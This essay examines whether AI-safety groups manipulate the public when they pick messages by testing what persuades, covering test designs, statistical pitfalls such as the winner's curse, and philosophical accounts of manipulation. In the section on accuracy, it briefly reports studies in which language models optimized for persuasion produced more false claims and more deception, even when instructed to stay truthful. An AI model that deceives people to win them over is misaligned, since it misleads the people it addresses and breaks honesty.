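# Is it manipulative to choose AI risk messages by testing what persuades?

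## How a message test works and what it selects for

Message testing means showing people alternative wordings or themes, comparing their responses, and using the results to decide what to tell everyone else. Advertisers and political campaigns have long done this. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through one company, Swayable, on more than 500,000 people. Organisations that warn about AI now test messages too, usually on far smaller budgets. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. That sounds like science fiction to a lot of people, and testing might show which words get past this reaction.

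Message testing also makes some people uneasy, because a group that keeps whichever sentence persuades people most can look as though it is manipulating its audience rather than informing it. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but it is hard to judge any particular case without knowing what the test measured and what rule the group used to choose a message from the results.

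### One test, step by step

Suppose a small group wants the public to support outside oversight of AI companies because it believes AI systems could escape human control. Its staff draft twenty versions of the message. Some differ in framing, meaning which true aspects of the issue they stress and what words they use. For example, one opens with what researchers believe, and another with an incident in a laboratory. The drafting already limits the result, because the group can only choose among the messages its staff wrote.

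Testing is useful because even an experienced copywriter may struggle to predict which messages will persuade. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code 617 campaign advertisements for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. These features predicted very little about which advertisements persuaded, and those that seemed to matter in the 2018 races for lower offices did not show a similar pattern in 2020.

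Next the group chooses an outcome measure, which is the response the test records. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yanni asked who was testing AI safety messages and listed five things worth measuring: whether people notice a message, remember it, like it and act on it, and what it brings to mind. The list doesn't include whether people come away believing something true. A comprehension test would measure that, and AI groups could run one on the same panel for about the same money.

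The group then needs respondents, whom most small organisations recruit through an online panel such as Prolific, which pays members to fill in surveys. When Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, tested news items about AI on Prolific, a commenter warned that its members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A wording may therefore do best on Prolific only because it works on educated liberals.

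Finally, the group compares the responses and picks a winner. The usual measure is lift, though not every test can measure it. Lift is the difference in the outcome measure between people who saw the message and people who did not.

### Four designs

MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a survey method in which each person sees a few messages, say four out of twenty, and picks the most and least compelling. The person repeats this perhaps a dozen times with other sets of four. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. Forcing a choice helps because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all a four out of five. But the scores are only relative, so one message will rank first even if people find all twenty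 unconvincing. People are also judging what sounds compelling, which may differ from what would change their own minds. The Seismic Foundation used this design to rank AI harms.

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider while they listen to a script, and software averages the positions second by second into a line. Scriptwriters look for the phrase where the line jumps or dips. No other design locates a reaction within a text so precisely. But the dial records only the reaction in the moment, and someone who turns it down at an unwelcome fact may believe that fact an hour later. The test also can't measure lift, because it has no comparison group.

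A before-and-after survey asks the same question twice, with the message in between. Georgiadis gave 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or a video about AI, and their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard in which Soares himself argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median rose more because the answers came in wide bins and it moved from one bin to the next.

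The problem with this design is that answers can change between the two questions for reasons other than the message. People who have just read about extinction can guess what the survey is for when they are asked the extinction question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher numbers, and that people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical.

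The Swayable experiments randomly assigned people to watch either a campaign's advertisement or a placebo, a public service video on a topic such as texting while driving. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because both groups watched a video and answered the same questions, the effects of taking part cancel out, and the remaining difference between the groups is the lift. The average lift in vote choice was small, at 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The true effects varied around those averages with standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points (the first figure is from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the article's 1.5). These effects were measured minutes after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues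 expect much smaller ones in the field.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment on AI messages that used both of the last two designs. It had 815 usable responses in total. The researchers randomly assigned some readers to texts that described AI either in human terms ("how they think") or in mechanical terms, and the choice of language made little or no difference to their views. Another group read articles warning of catastrophic risk, and the researchers only compared this group's answers before and after reading. Afterward, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, which is closer to the subject of catastrophe warnings.

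### What a reported rise in concern can show

A cheaper shortcut is to ask people whether the message changed their minds. Noah Wilson did this in a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He recruited 20 friends and relatives, and paid $125.71 in total for 80 Prolific members. Each person read one of four short texts on catastrophic AI risk, which took about three minutes. One text gave experts' opinions, one explained how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run the family company, and one told a story of gradual loss of control. Wilson then asked how the reading had affected their concern, and 79% said that it had risen, 21% that it had risen a lot. He concluded that public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable.

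The 79% isn't enough to support that conclusion. Wilson had no control group and had not asked about concern beforehand, so he relied on people's own accounts of how they changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested how accurate such accounts are. They told some people about a sexual harassment allegation against a Republican state legislator, Tony Cornish, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. They then ran an experiment that randomly assigned who learned of the allegation. Learning of it cut Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale but had almost no effect on Democrats' support, presumably because few of them would have voted for Cornish anyway.

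Graham and Coppock argue that people use a question about change to report their current opinion, so a Democrat who says "less likely" means "I'm against him". Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, slightly worse than random guessing. The same problem appears outside partisan politics. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people said that a new variant had made them more concerned about COVID. Another group reported their concern and then what it would have been without the variant, and only 17% of them reported more concern with the variant than without it.

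So some of Wilson's 79% may have been saying that AI worries them. The texts probably had some effect, given what Hou and colleagues found with longer ones, but the pilot doesn't show how much.

Self-reports are less of a problem when the test is used only to compare texts. Wilson describes the assignment of texts as random, so higher reported concern among the readers of one text is a fair sign that it worked better. The loss-of-control story scored highest, at 1.88 on his scale, against 1.24 for the text on literal goals. But the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant, as Wilson says himself. He also reports an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 for concern, and mistakenly reads it as a moderate impact of the material. In this analysis Cohen's f measures how far the four texts differ from each other, not how much reading them changed people's concern. In a sample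 of 100, four equally effective texts would typically produce a value of about 0.18 by chance.

### Three rules for picking the winner

Even if the group has a trustworthy lift for each message, it still needs a selection rule for picking the winner from the results.

Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The table below shows four ways to tell the public about this, with invented test results. Lift is measured in points of support for a law on AI oversight, and a fact-checker has rated each sentence for accuracy from 0 to 10. The last column gives the share of readers who could afterwards say roughly what the typical researcher had answered.

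| Wording | Lift | Accuracy | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity." | 6 | 1 | 4% |
| B. "On average, AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 16%." | 5 | 9 | 22% |
| C. "The typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something as bad at one in twenty." | 3 | 9 | 81% |
| D. "Asked for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%." | 1 | 10 | 58% |

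If the rule is highest lift, A wins, and A is false.

If the group first sets an accuracy floor of 8, which a message must meet before its lift counts, A drops out and B wins. Every word of B is true, and the fact-checker who compared it with the survey was right to pass it. But most of B's readers now think a typical AI researcher sees a 16% chance of catastrophe, when half of the researchers surveyed said 5% or less.

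If the rule is to choose the wording with the highest lift among those that at least 70% of readers understand correctly, the group chooses C, which has two points less lift than B. D is the most carefully worded of the four, but it also falls short of 70%, because many people don't know what a median is.

The third rule is only as good as its comprehension question. A defender of B could say that the mean is a respectable summary, and that B would have passed easily if the test had asked for the average estimate. Somebody has to decide which false belief matters. It also matters whether wrong answers count against the reader or the text. Hou and colleagues quizzed their readers after each article and excluded anyone with fewer than seven of nine answers right, which is sensible for studying attentive readers. A comprehension test used to select messages counts wrong answers against the text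 instead.

### When testing costs accuracy

The first rule looks terrible in the invented example because the most persuasive wording is also the least accurate, but this need not be the case. How much accuracy a group loses by choosing messages for lift depends on how lift and accuracy are correlated across its drafts.

Score every draft for lift $L$ and accuracy $A$, and rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. The accuracy of a draft then splits into a part that goes with its lift and a remainder $e$ that has nothing to do with lift and averages zero:

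$$A = rL + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$$

Picking the draft with the highest lift affects only the first part. The highest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winner's expected accuracy is $1.87r$ standard deviations above the average draft's.

With $r = -0.3$, the winner is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations less accurate than the average draft, a level that about 71% of drafts exceed. With $r = 0$, testing does not change the winner's expected accuracy. With $r = 0.3$, the winner is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations more accurate than average, so testing would improve accuracy even if the group cared only about persuasion.

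Going from five drafts to a hundred only about doubles the multiplier, from 1.16 to 2.51. How widely the drafts vary in accuracy matters more, because a loss of 0.56 standard deviations is small when the spread is small. If the writers discard every false or slanted draft before the test, choosing the most persuasive of the rest can reduce accuracy only slightly, even at a very unfavorable value of $r$.

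Part of the dispute over whether testing corrupts a message is about a number that researchers could measure by having fact-checkers score the losing drafts as well as the winner. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk messages, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue about British politics. At each turn, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least twelve candidates. For the open-source chatbots, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, which suggests a mildly negative $r$. But falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people, since a chatbot told to use made-up information made more false claims and was no more persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training language models to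 win over simulated customers, voters and social media users increased deception and disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

Human persuaders may be different. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were least persuasive when they argued for false claims that they thought were false, and most persuasive when they argued for true claims that they had at first got wrong. This hints at a positive $r$, at least when the persuader has to argue in person. Testing a short slogan on a survey panel differs greatly from all of these settings, and it is reasonable to expect $r$ to vary between batches of drafts.

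All of this defines accuracy as whatever the raters scored. If they score the sentences rather than what readers end up believing, wording B counts as accurate, and a group could find that $r$ is well above zero and still mislead people.

### Why the winner's lift is too high

Choosing the best of 20 wordings also exaggerates the winner's effect, whether or not the message is truthful. Suppose each wording would raise support by exactly 3 points. The group shows each one to 1,000 people and asks a yes-or-no question that splits opinion about evenly. Because of chance differences in who sees it, each wording's result will be about 1.6 points too high or too low. The luckiest of the 20 will beat its true value by about 1.87 × 1.6, or 3 points. The group will then announce a winner with a lift of 6 points, half of which is due to luck.

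Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, trace it to the fact that the highest measured result is, on average, at least as great as the highest true value. The message that comes first is usually both good and lucky. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the exaggeration grows with the noise in the measurements and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Message tests are prone to it because the true differences between messages tend to be small. In Swayable's presidential tests of 2020, the true effects of advertisements varied by only 0.3 points, and about 700 people saw each one. A yes-or-no question put to 700 people has an error of about 1.9 points. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted for party and ideology, which reduces the noise a good deal, but probably not to 0.3 points. Wilson's loss-of-control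 story had only 25 readers, so its lead should be much smaller in any rerun.

The group may still have picked the right message. Berman and colleagues distinguish the error in the winner's estimated value from what they call regret, the loss from choosing something other than the true best. Regret depends only on which message the group picks, and ranking the messages by their uncorrected results on all the data keeps it low. Even noisy tests can be worth paying for. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a campaign could sensibly spend more than a tenth of its media budget on them, because even a slight improvement in an advertisement adds up to a large gain when millions of people see it.

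The winner's measured effect needs correcting for luck. The obvious fix is to test the winner again on new people and report only the second result. When money is short, a group can split its sample, pick the winner on one part and measure it on the other, then swap the parts and average the results. Berman and colleagues found that this method, called cross-fitting, removes the bias best when the messages are about equally good, and that the uncorrected figure is fine when one message is far ahead. Cross-fitting also makes the estimate noisier, so a group that uses it may no longer be able to tell whether its winner beats the message it was already using.

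## The argument that choosing words by their effect is manipulative, and the replies

Retesting the winner tells a group how persuasive its message really is. It doesn't answer people who think the group shouldn't have chosen its message by persuasiveness in the first place. Their argument has three premises:

1. The group picks its wording because that wording moves people.
2. What moves people need not be what gives them a good reason.
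3. To be indifferent to that difference is to treat people's reasoning as a mechanism to operate.

The conclusion is that a group which chooses by lift manipulates its audience, even if everything it publishes is true.

The idea behind premise 3 is old. Kant complained that orators move people like machines. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes something very close to a message test, in which an algorithm tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever raise some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on tricks that most people would call manipulation if a person had picked them on purpose.

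Premises 1 and 2 don't show that the group is indifferent. A doctor may look for the words that will get a patient to take his pills and still care whether the patient understands what they are for. The argument therefore needs a further fact about how the group chooses its words, and an account of manipulation on which that fact matters.

Two imaginary advocates, Mara and Tom, help to separate the accounts. Both publish wording C from the invented test: "The typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something as bad at one in twenty." The sentence is true and most readers understand it. Mara's group chose it because it had the highest lift of the twenty drafts they tested, which did not include wordings A and B because nobody on her staff had thought of them. Tom tested nothing and chose it because he thought it was the clearest of his own drafts. Their readers see the same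 words and learn the same fact, so is only Mara manipulating them?

### Looking for the fault in what happens to the reader

Many philosophers have held that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Taken literally, "bypasses" covers very few cases. The standard example is a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary guilt trips and exaggerations don't work like that, since they give the victim something to think about. Wording C does too, so if manipulation has to bypass reason completely, neither advocate is guilty of it.

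"Subverts" is more promising. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a Dr. Rasmussin, whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, which is equally true, and she decides the treatment is too risky. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated her. She wanted every chance of a longer life, and would still have asked for the treatment if he had told her the survival rate.

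Wording C can also be reversed without changing the estimate: "The typical AI researcher puts the chance that humanity avoids extinction or anything as bad at nineteen in twenty." If C raises support for an oversight law by three points and the reversed version doesn't raise it at all, the estimate can't explain the gap, because both sentences report the same one. Part of the gap may still be reasonable, because readers can take the choice of "one in twenty" as a hint that the writer finds the number alarming. The rest is a framing effect, as in the doctor's case.

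This makes premise 2 more precise. When two drafts report different facts, one may have more lift because its fact is a better reason. When they report the same fact in different words, most of the difference in lift has to come from the wording. A typical batch includes drafts that differ in both ways, and ranking them by lift doesn't separate the two effects.

The framing effect doesn't separate Mara from Tom either, because Tom's readers get the same three points from the same frame. If the effect alone made the sentence manipulative, Tom would be manipulating people by accident, which is hard to accept. Dr. Rasmussin looks bad because he knew about the effect and used it.

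Gorin concludes that manipulation need not subvert reason. He starts from Mills's remark that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, and adds that the reverse is also true, so someone who cares only about what works will offer good reasons whenever they work better. His main example is a presidential candidate named Green, who cares only about global warming and knows she can't win on it. She asks polling experts which issues excite voters, adopts the most popular position on everything else, argues well for those positions and wins. Then she pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were the right ones and people had good reason to vote for her platform.

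If he is right, Mara can't defend herself just by pointing out that her sentence is true and relevant. But Green didn't only consult pollsters; she also hid her campaign's purpose from people who would have rejected it. Without the secret climate agenda, she would look like a politician who found out what voters wanted and gave it to them. Gorin's other examples of manipulation by good arguments also involve a hidden purpose. One man gives a friend two months of sound advice so that the friend will later believe a lie. Another presents the best arguments against God's existence to a religious cousin, because he expects the cousin to kill himself and leave him money. These cases show that good reasons can serve a manipulative plan, but not that choosing reasons by their effect is enough to make a plan manipulative, which the charge against Mara requires.

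Perhaps choosing words by their effect is manipulative because the choice is concealed. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In one example, a man plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. The friends meant well, and he made what he himself considers the better decision, but Susser and colleagues still say that the friends manipulated him, because they steered him without his knowing it. Friends who openly wave martinis at him are, on this definition, only tempting him.

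On this view, openness is a defence of wording C, but its truth is not. It is hard to say how much has to be open. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet don't know which psychological processes make it effective. Susser and colleagues answer that they don't need to, as long as their ordinary assumptions hold. Smokers correctly assume that health officials put the picture there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that people would drink instead, the same picture would be a hidden influence.

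By that standard, it matters where Mara publishes. People who pick up a campaign leaflet assume that the campaign wants to persuade them and has polished its words, and in Mara's case they are right. If she puts the sentence in a document called "What experts think: a neutral briefing", readers will assume that somebody chose its contents for their importance, and she will be exploiting their mistake. Tom could publish the same briefing without manipulating anyone, at least if he thinks the fact is important. Mara would not be manipulating readers in either place if she added a note saying "we tested twenty versions of this message and printed the most persuasive".

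Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, thinks this defence is too easy. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who starts to see advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it. She had no plans for children, but the advertisements still make her doubt herself. Klenk thinks they are manipulative although nothing about them is hidden from her. He also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, an act stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, so the manipulator's guilt depends on how alert the victim is. Susser and colleagues would reply that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If it still moves her, she has acted on a bad reason, which people often do without being manipulated.

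If Susser and colleagues are right, a group can answer the charge of manipulation by disclosing that it tests its messages, but if Klenk is right, it could explain on every leaflet how it chose the wording and still be manipulating people.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doesn't require manipulation to be hidden either. Klenk quotes his definition, as do Susser and colleagues: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, and it makes Mara and Tom equally manipulative, because their identical sentences prompt the same amount of reflection. A sentence with a number and a source probably engages that capacity fairly well, while a photograph of a mushroom cloud would engage it less.

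Sunstein's definition is more useful for comparing tests than for comparing advocates. A dial test selects words by how people react before they can reflect. A group that asks about support a week later, after people have talked to their families and perhaps read a reply, is at least selecting words that still persuade after some thought. The definition's weak point is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues object that if tricking the kidnapper is justified, he presumably got as much engagement as he was due, which makes it sufficient, so by Sunstein's own definition nobody manipulated him. It seems better to say that the rescuers did manipulate the kidnapper and were justified in doing so.

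### Looking for the fault in the sender

The accounts that separate Mara from Tom most sharply look at why the sender chose the words.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating people means trying to move these levers away from the settings that the manipulator believes are ideal. Noggle bases this focus on the manipulator's beliefs on an analogy with lying, since a person who asserts something he disbelieves is lying even if it happens to be true.

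On Noggle's account, strong emotion is therefore no sign of manipulation. If someone describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail because she thinks the listener cares too little about them, Noggle says she has "surely" not manipulated him. An advocate who expects AI to kill everyone can describe this as frighteningly as she likes without manipulating anyone, as long as she thinks the fear fits the danger. But a true statement can be manipulative if the speaker uses it as a red herring. An omission can also be manipulative, and Noggle gives the example of a charity that collects money for a good cause without mentioning how much of it goes on salaries.

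By this test, Mara's choice of wording C is not manipulative. She thinks people should know what researchers believe, and she uses C to tell them. It doesn't matter that she found C with a survey panel. Even if she privately puts the risk at 50% and expects readers to adopt the researchers' 5% as their own estimate, she is moving most of them closer to what she thinks is the truth. Noggle says in a footnote that manipulation means trying to make people fall *further* short of the ideal than they already do.

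Wording B, the true sentence about the 16% average, is different because most readers misunderstood it. If Mara knew this and published B because of it, she would be manipulating people with an accurate sentence. If she had measured only lift, she wouldn't know what readers believed afterwards and couldn't intend to mislead them. Noggle's account therefore awkwardly implies that a group testing messages can avoid being manipulative by not asking what its readers understood. The philosopher Marcia Baron's view avoids this implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people can manipulate others by aiming to get their way while being reckless about how they do it.

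Noggle's account is also lenient toward fanatics. He accepts that a sincere advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, because the racist believes the fear is appropriate. Both are still open to other moral criticism, and Noggle says the sincere racist may be worse than one who only pretends. But his account implies that the more certain an AI group is of catastrophe, the less it can be guilty of manipulation, however poor its grounds for certainty. People who worry about tested messages often have this sort of group in mind.

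Klenk puts the fault in carelessness, which even a sincere person can be guilty of. On his definition, someone manipulates you if he chooses a method to get you to do, think or feel something without caring whether it shows you any reasons you have to do so. He suggests that such a person typically thinks, though not necessarily consciously, "I want you to do this, and I would have chosen this method even if it had not shown you why you should." *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper that defends the same idea, adds that trickery accounts such as Noggle's mistake a side effect of manipulation for its aim, because manipulators choose a method for reasons unrelated to whether it spoils anyone's beliefs.

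This almost describes a selection rule. Whether Mara is careless in Klenk's sense depends on what she would have published if the results had been different. Her rule was to publish the wording with the highest lift, so if someone on her staff had drafted wording A, she would have published a falsehood. She therefore disregarded whether her method reveals reasons, and on Klenk's account she is manipulating her readers even though her sentence is true and clear. Tom isn't manipulating his, because he would have dropped the sentence if he had found it unclear.

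One reason Mara's readers might mind, even though they got the same sentence as Tom's, is that readers decide whom to trust partly on past performance. Somebody who finds Mara's leaflet accurate will believe the next one more readily, but the first was accurate by coincidence, and her rule doesn't ensure that the second will be. Still, if lift and accuracy are positively correlated across her drafts, her leaflets could even be more accurate than Tom's over the years. Klenk would then have to say that she was manipulating people all along, to their benefit. He can accept this because he doesn't treat "manipulative" as a term of condemnation. He thinks that parents often manipulate young children and are often right to, and he grants that a great many ordinary sales are manipulative too.

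Klenk supports the charge more fully than anyone else here, but his version of it is weaker than it sounds. It also isn't an objection to testing itself, since a copywriter who picks a line by ear because she can tell it will affect people is as careless as Mara, though she has worse data. Tom's aim clears him of the charge, but it wouldn't if by "clearest" he only meant that he liked the rhythm.

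Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a similar indifference. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. A bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, picks his words to suit his purpose without caring whether they are true, though they may well be. Wording C is a fair example when it comes from Mara, since its truth played no part in her choice. It would not be one if she had a fact-checker throw out false drafts before the test. Frankfurt's complaint is therefore easier to meet than Klenk's, because a sender can care whether a sentence is true without caring what it does to the reader's understanding.

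Jürgen Habermas, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), distinguishes speech that aims at understanding from strategic speech, which aims to get a result from the listener. A speaker who wants an understanding claims that what she says is true, that she has the right to say it and that she means it, and the listener can challenge each claim. Habermas uses the word manipulation for cases where one side acts strategically while letting the other believe that both are seeking an understanding. If a reader asks Mara why she put it that way, "Because it raised support for the law by three points" is an honest answer, but it gives the reader no reason to support the law. "Because people understood it" would have answered the reader's question. Mara can still defend the truth of the sentence by producing the survey, so her speech isn't entirely strategic. But she also gives the impression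 that she chose this fact and this wording for the reader's sake, which is doubtful.

### Which replies survive

Philosophers may never settle which account of manipulation is correct. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews the attempts, raises the suspicion that no definition captures it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill, who has written on manipulation in advertising, suggests a way to proceed without settling the definition, by identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. In message testing, that feature is the sender's indifference to whether people have been given a reason. A good reply has to show that the sender isn't indifferent, or that her indifference doesn't matter.

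**Writers must choose some wording anyway.** This is a reply to premise 1. No neutral version of the researchers' estimate exists. A writer has to say "one in twenty" or "nineteen in twenty", or give both in some order, and each choice will sway some readers. Since writers can't avoid this influence, the reply goes, choosing it deliberately can't be manipulative.

The fact that every wording has some effect doesn't justify picking a wording *for* its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this reasoning with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car and can't help bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the same job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

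The reply is right that a group can't avoid the problem by not testing. A group that doesn't test will still frame the issue somehow, by habit or by the taste of whoever writes the leaflets, and there is no reason to expect habit to be fair to readers. Tom had to choose a frame too. But the answer to the reply works, because having to choose a frame doesn't show that lift is an acceptable basis for the choice.

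**Testing shows where readers misunderstand.** This reply also attacks premise 1, by denying that groups test only to find out what moves people. Tom thinks his sentence is clear, but he wrote it, and writers are poor judges of their own clarity. He might well have picked wording D, which was the most careful of the four and still confused many readers. A third advocate, Ruth, might run a comprehension test and publish the wording that most people understand correctly. She would be taking more care than Tom over whether her words reveal anything to readers, so on Klenk's account she would be further from manipulation than he is. She could also easily answer Habermas's question.

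The reply succeeds fully for comprehension tests, and it answers any objection to testing as such. Mara can't use it, though, because she measured lift rather than understanding. Lift is sometimes a rough measure of understanding, since confused readers may not be moved. But readers who think a sentence is more alarming than it is will also be moved, perhaps more than those who understand it, and their responses will raise the lift score. To rule this out, Mara would have to ask her readers what they understood, as Ruth did.

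**Adapting to an audience can respect its judgment.** The political theorist Bryan Garsten defends rhetoric along these lines in *Saving Persuasion* (2006). People judge with the opinions, loyalties and feelings they already have, so a speaker who wants to change their minds has to start there. If she uses only the arguments that convince her own circle, she isn't showing her listeners more respect, and she may be ignoring them. This is mainly an objection to premise 2. On this view, the gap between what moves people and what gives them a reason is narrower than the premise suggests, because a consideration that connects with someone's existing concerns is often a reason for that person.

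Garsten draws on Aristotle, whose *Rhetoric* treats the speaker's character and the listeners' emotions as proper means of persuasion alongside argument. But Aristotle criticised speaking manuals for teaching little except how to stir up feelings unrelated to the case, and compared working a juror up to anger or pity with bending a ruler before using it. He also said that the task of rhetoric is to see what means of persuasion a case offers, which is different from persuading by whatever means work.

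Much of this reply is right. Emotion and reason aren't opposites, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a graphic portrayal of the dangers of texting while driving isn't obviously manipulative, even if it tells people nothing new. A group that talks to nurses about AI in hospitals and to parents about AI in schools may be respecting both. But the reply defends a speaker who thinks about why a consideration should matter to her listeners. Mara can learn from a ranking of twenty drafts that one of them worked, but not why. It may have connected with something people care about, or it may have distorted their judgment. An assembly in Aristotle's time could also hear the other side before it voted, whereas a survey panel usually reads one message and answers straight away.

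Adaptation can also turn into pretence. Gorin describes a candidate who connects very well with religious voters' convictions by quoting Scripture, though he doesn't believe a word of it. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a condition that rules him out, which is that persuaders shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. That seems about right as a limit on adapting. A group that is mainly afraid of extinction could still talk about job losses if it really thinks they are a reason for the law it wants, but it couldn't feign a concern because the concern tested well.

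**An accuracy floor removes the indifference.** Premise 3 applies to people who don't care about the difference between moving someone and giving them a reason, but a group that discards inaccurate drafts before looking at lift evidently cares about something besides moving people. If Mara had used a floor, she wouldn't have published wording A, whatever its score.

How much this helps her depends on what the floor measures. If it covers only the sentences themselves, Mara publishes B. She then satisfies Frankfurt, because the truth of the sentence mattered to her choice, but not Klenk, because she is still indifferent to whether readers end up with the reason or with a mistake. If she adds a comprehension requirement, she publishes C instead, and the answer to Klenk's question changes, because she would not have chosen this wording if it had failed to show readers the fact it reports. She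 still uses lift at the last step, but only to choose among messages that have all passed, and it is hard to see what readers could still complain about.

The remaining complaint is that a message can be true and well understood but still manipulative. Suppose that a sentence about a technology executive's private survival bunker persuades more people than any other draft. It is true and everybody understands it, so it meets both requirements, but it is hardly a reason to support one law over another. Noggle would call it a red herring if the group itself thinks it is beside the point. Omissions raise the same problem. A test of twenty drafts tends to favor the ones that leave out an unwelcome qualification, though each sentence can be accurate and clear on its own. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by AI systems,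 give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation. Fact-checking and quizzes can't find that line, so the group's staff have to ask, before the test, whether they would offer each draft as a reason to someone whose judgment they respected, and whether that person would feel cheated on learning what it left out.

With that addition, the reply holds. Mara can choose by lift without being indifferent, provided she uses it only to decide among messages she would have been willing to defend anyway. The reply does not defend her original rule, which was to pick whichever of her staff's messages had the highest lift. Klenk's account implies that she manipulated her readers by following that rule, even though the sentence they read was good, while Noggle's implies that she did not, because she never tried to lead them astray.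 Klenk's answer seems better here, because a reader deciding whether to rely on Mara needs to know how she chooses, and knowing that she is sincere doesn't help much.

### Whether high stakes could justify it

Calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with the example of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. Her interrogator can get her to reveal its location only by manipulating her, and almost nobody thinks he should let the bomb explode instead.

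Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation in such a case still counts against the act. One view is that manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator does right, but he should have used an honest method if he had one. Another view is that the usual presumption against manipulation can lapse altogether, as it does when a chess player sets a trap. Baron thinks that the presumption sometimes lapses and that, where it doesn't, other considerations may still outweigh the wrong. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts a lot of everyday tact as manipulation. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right.

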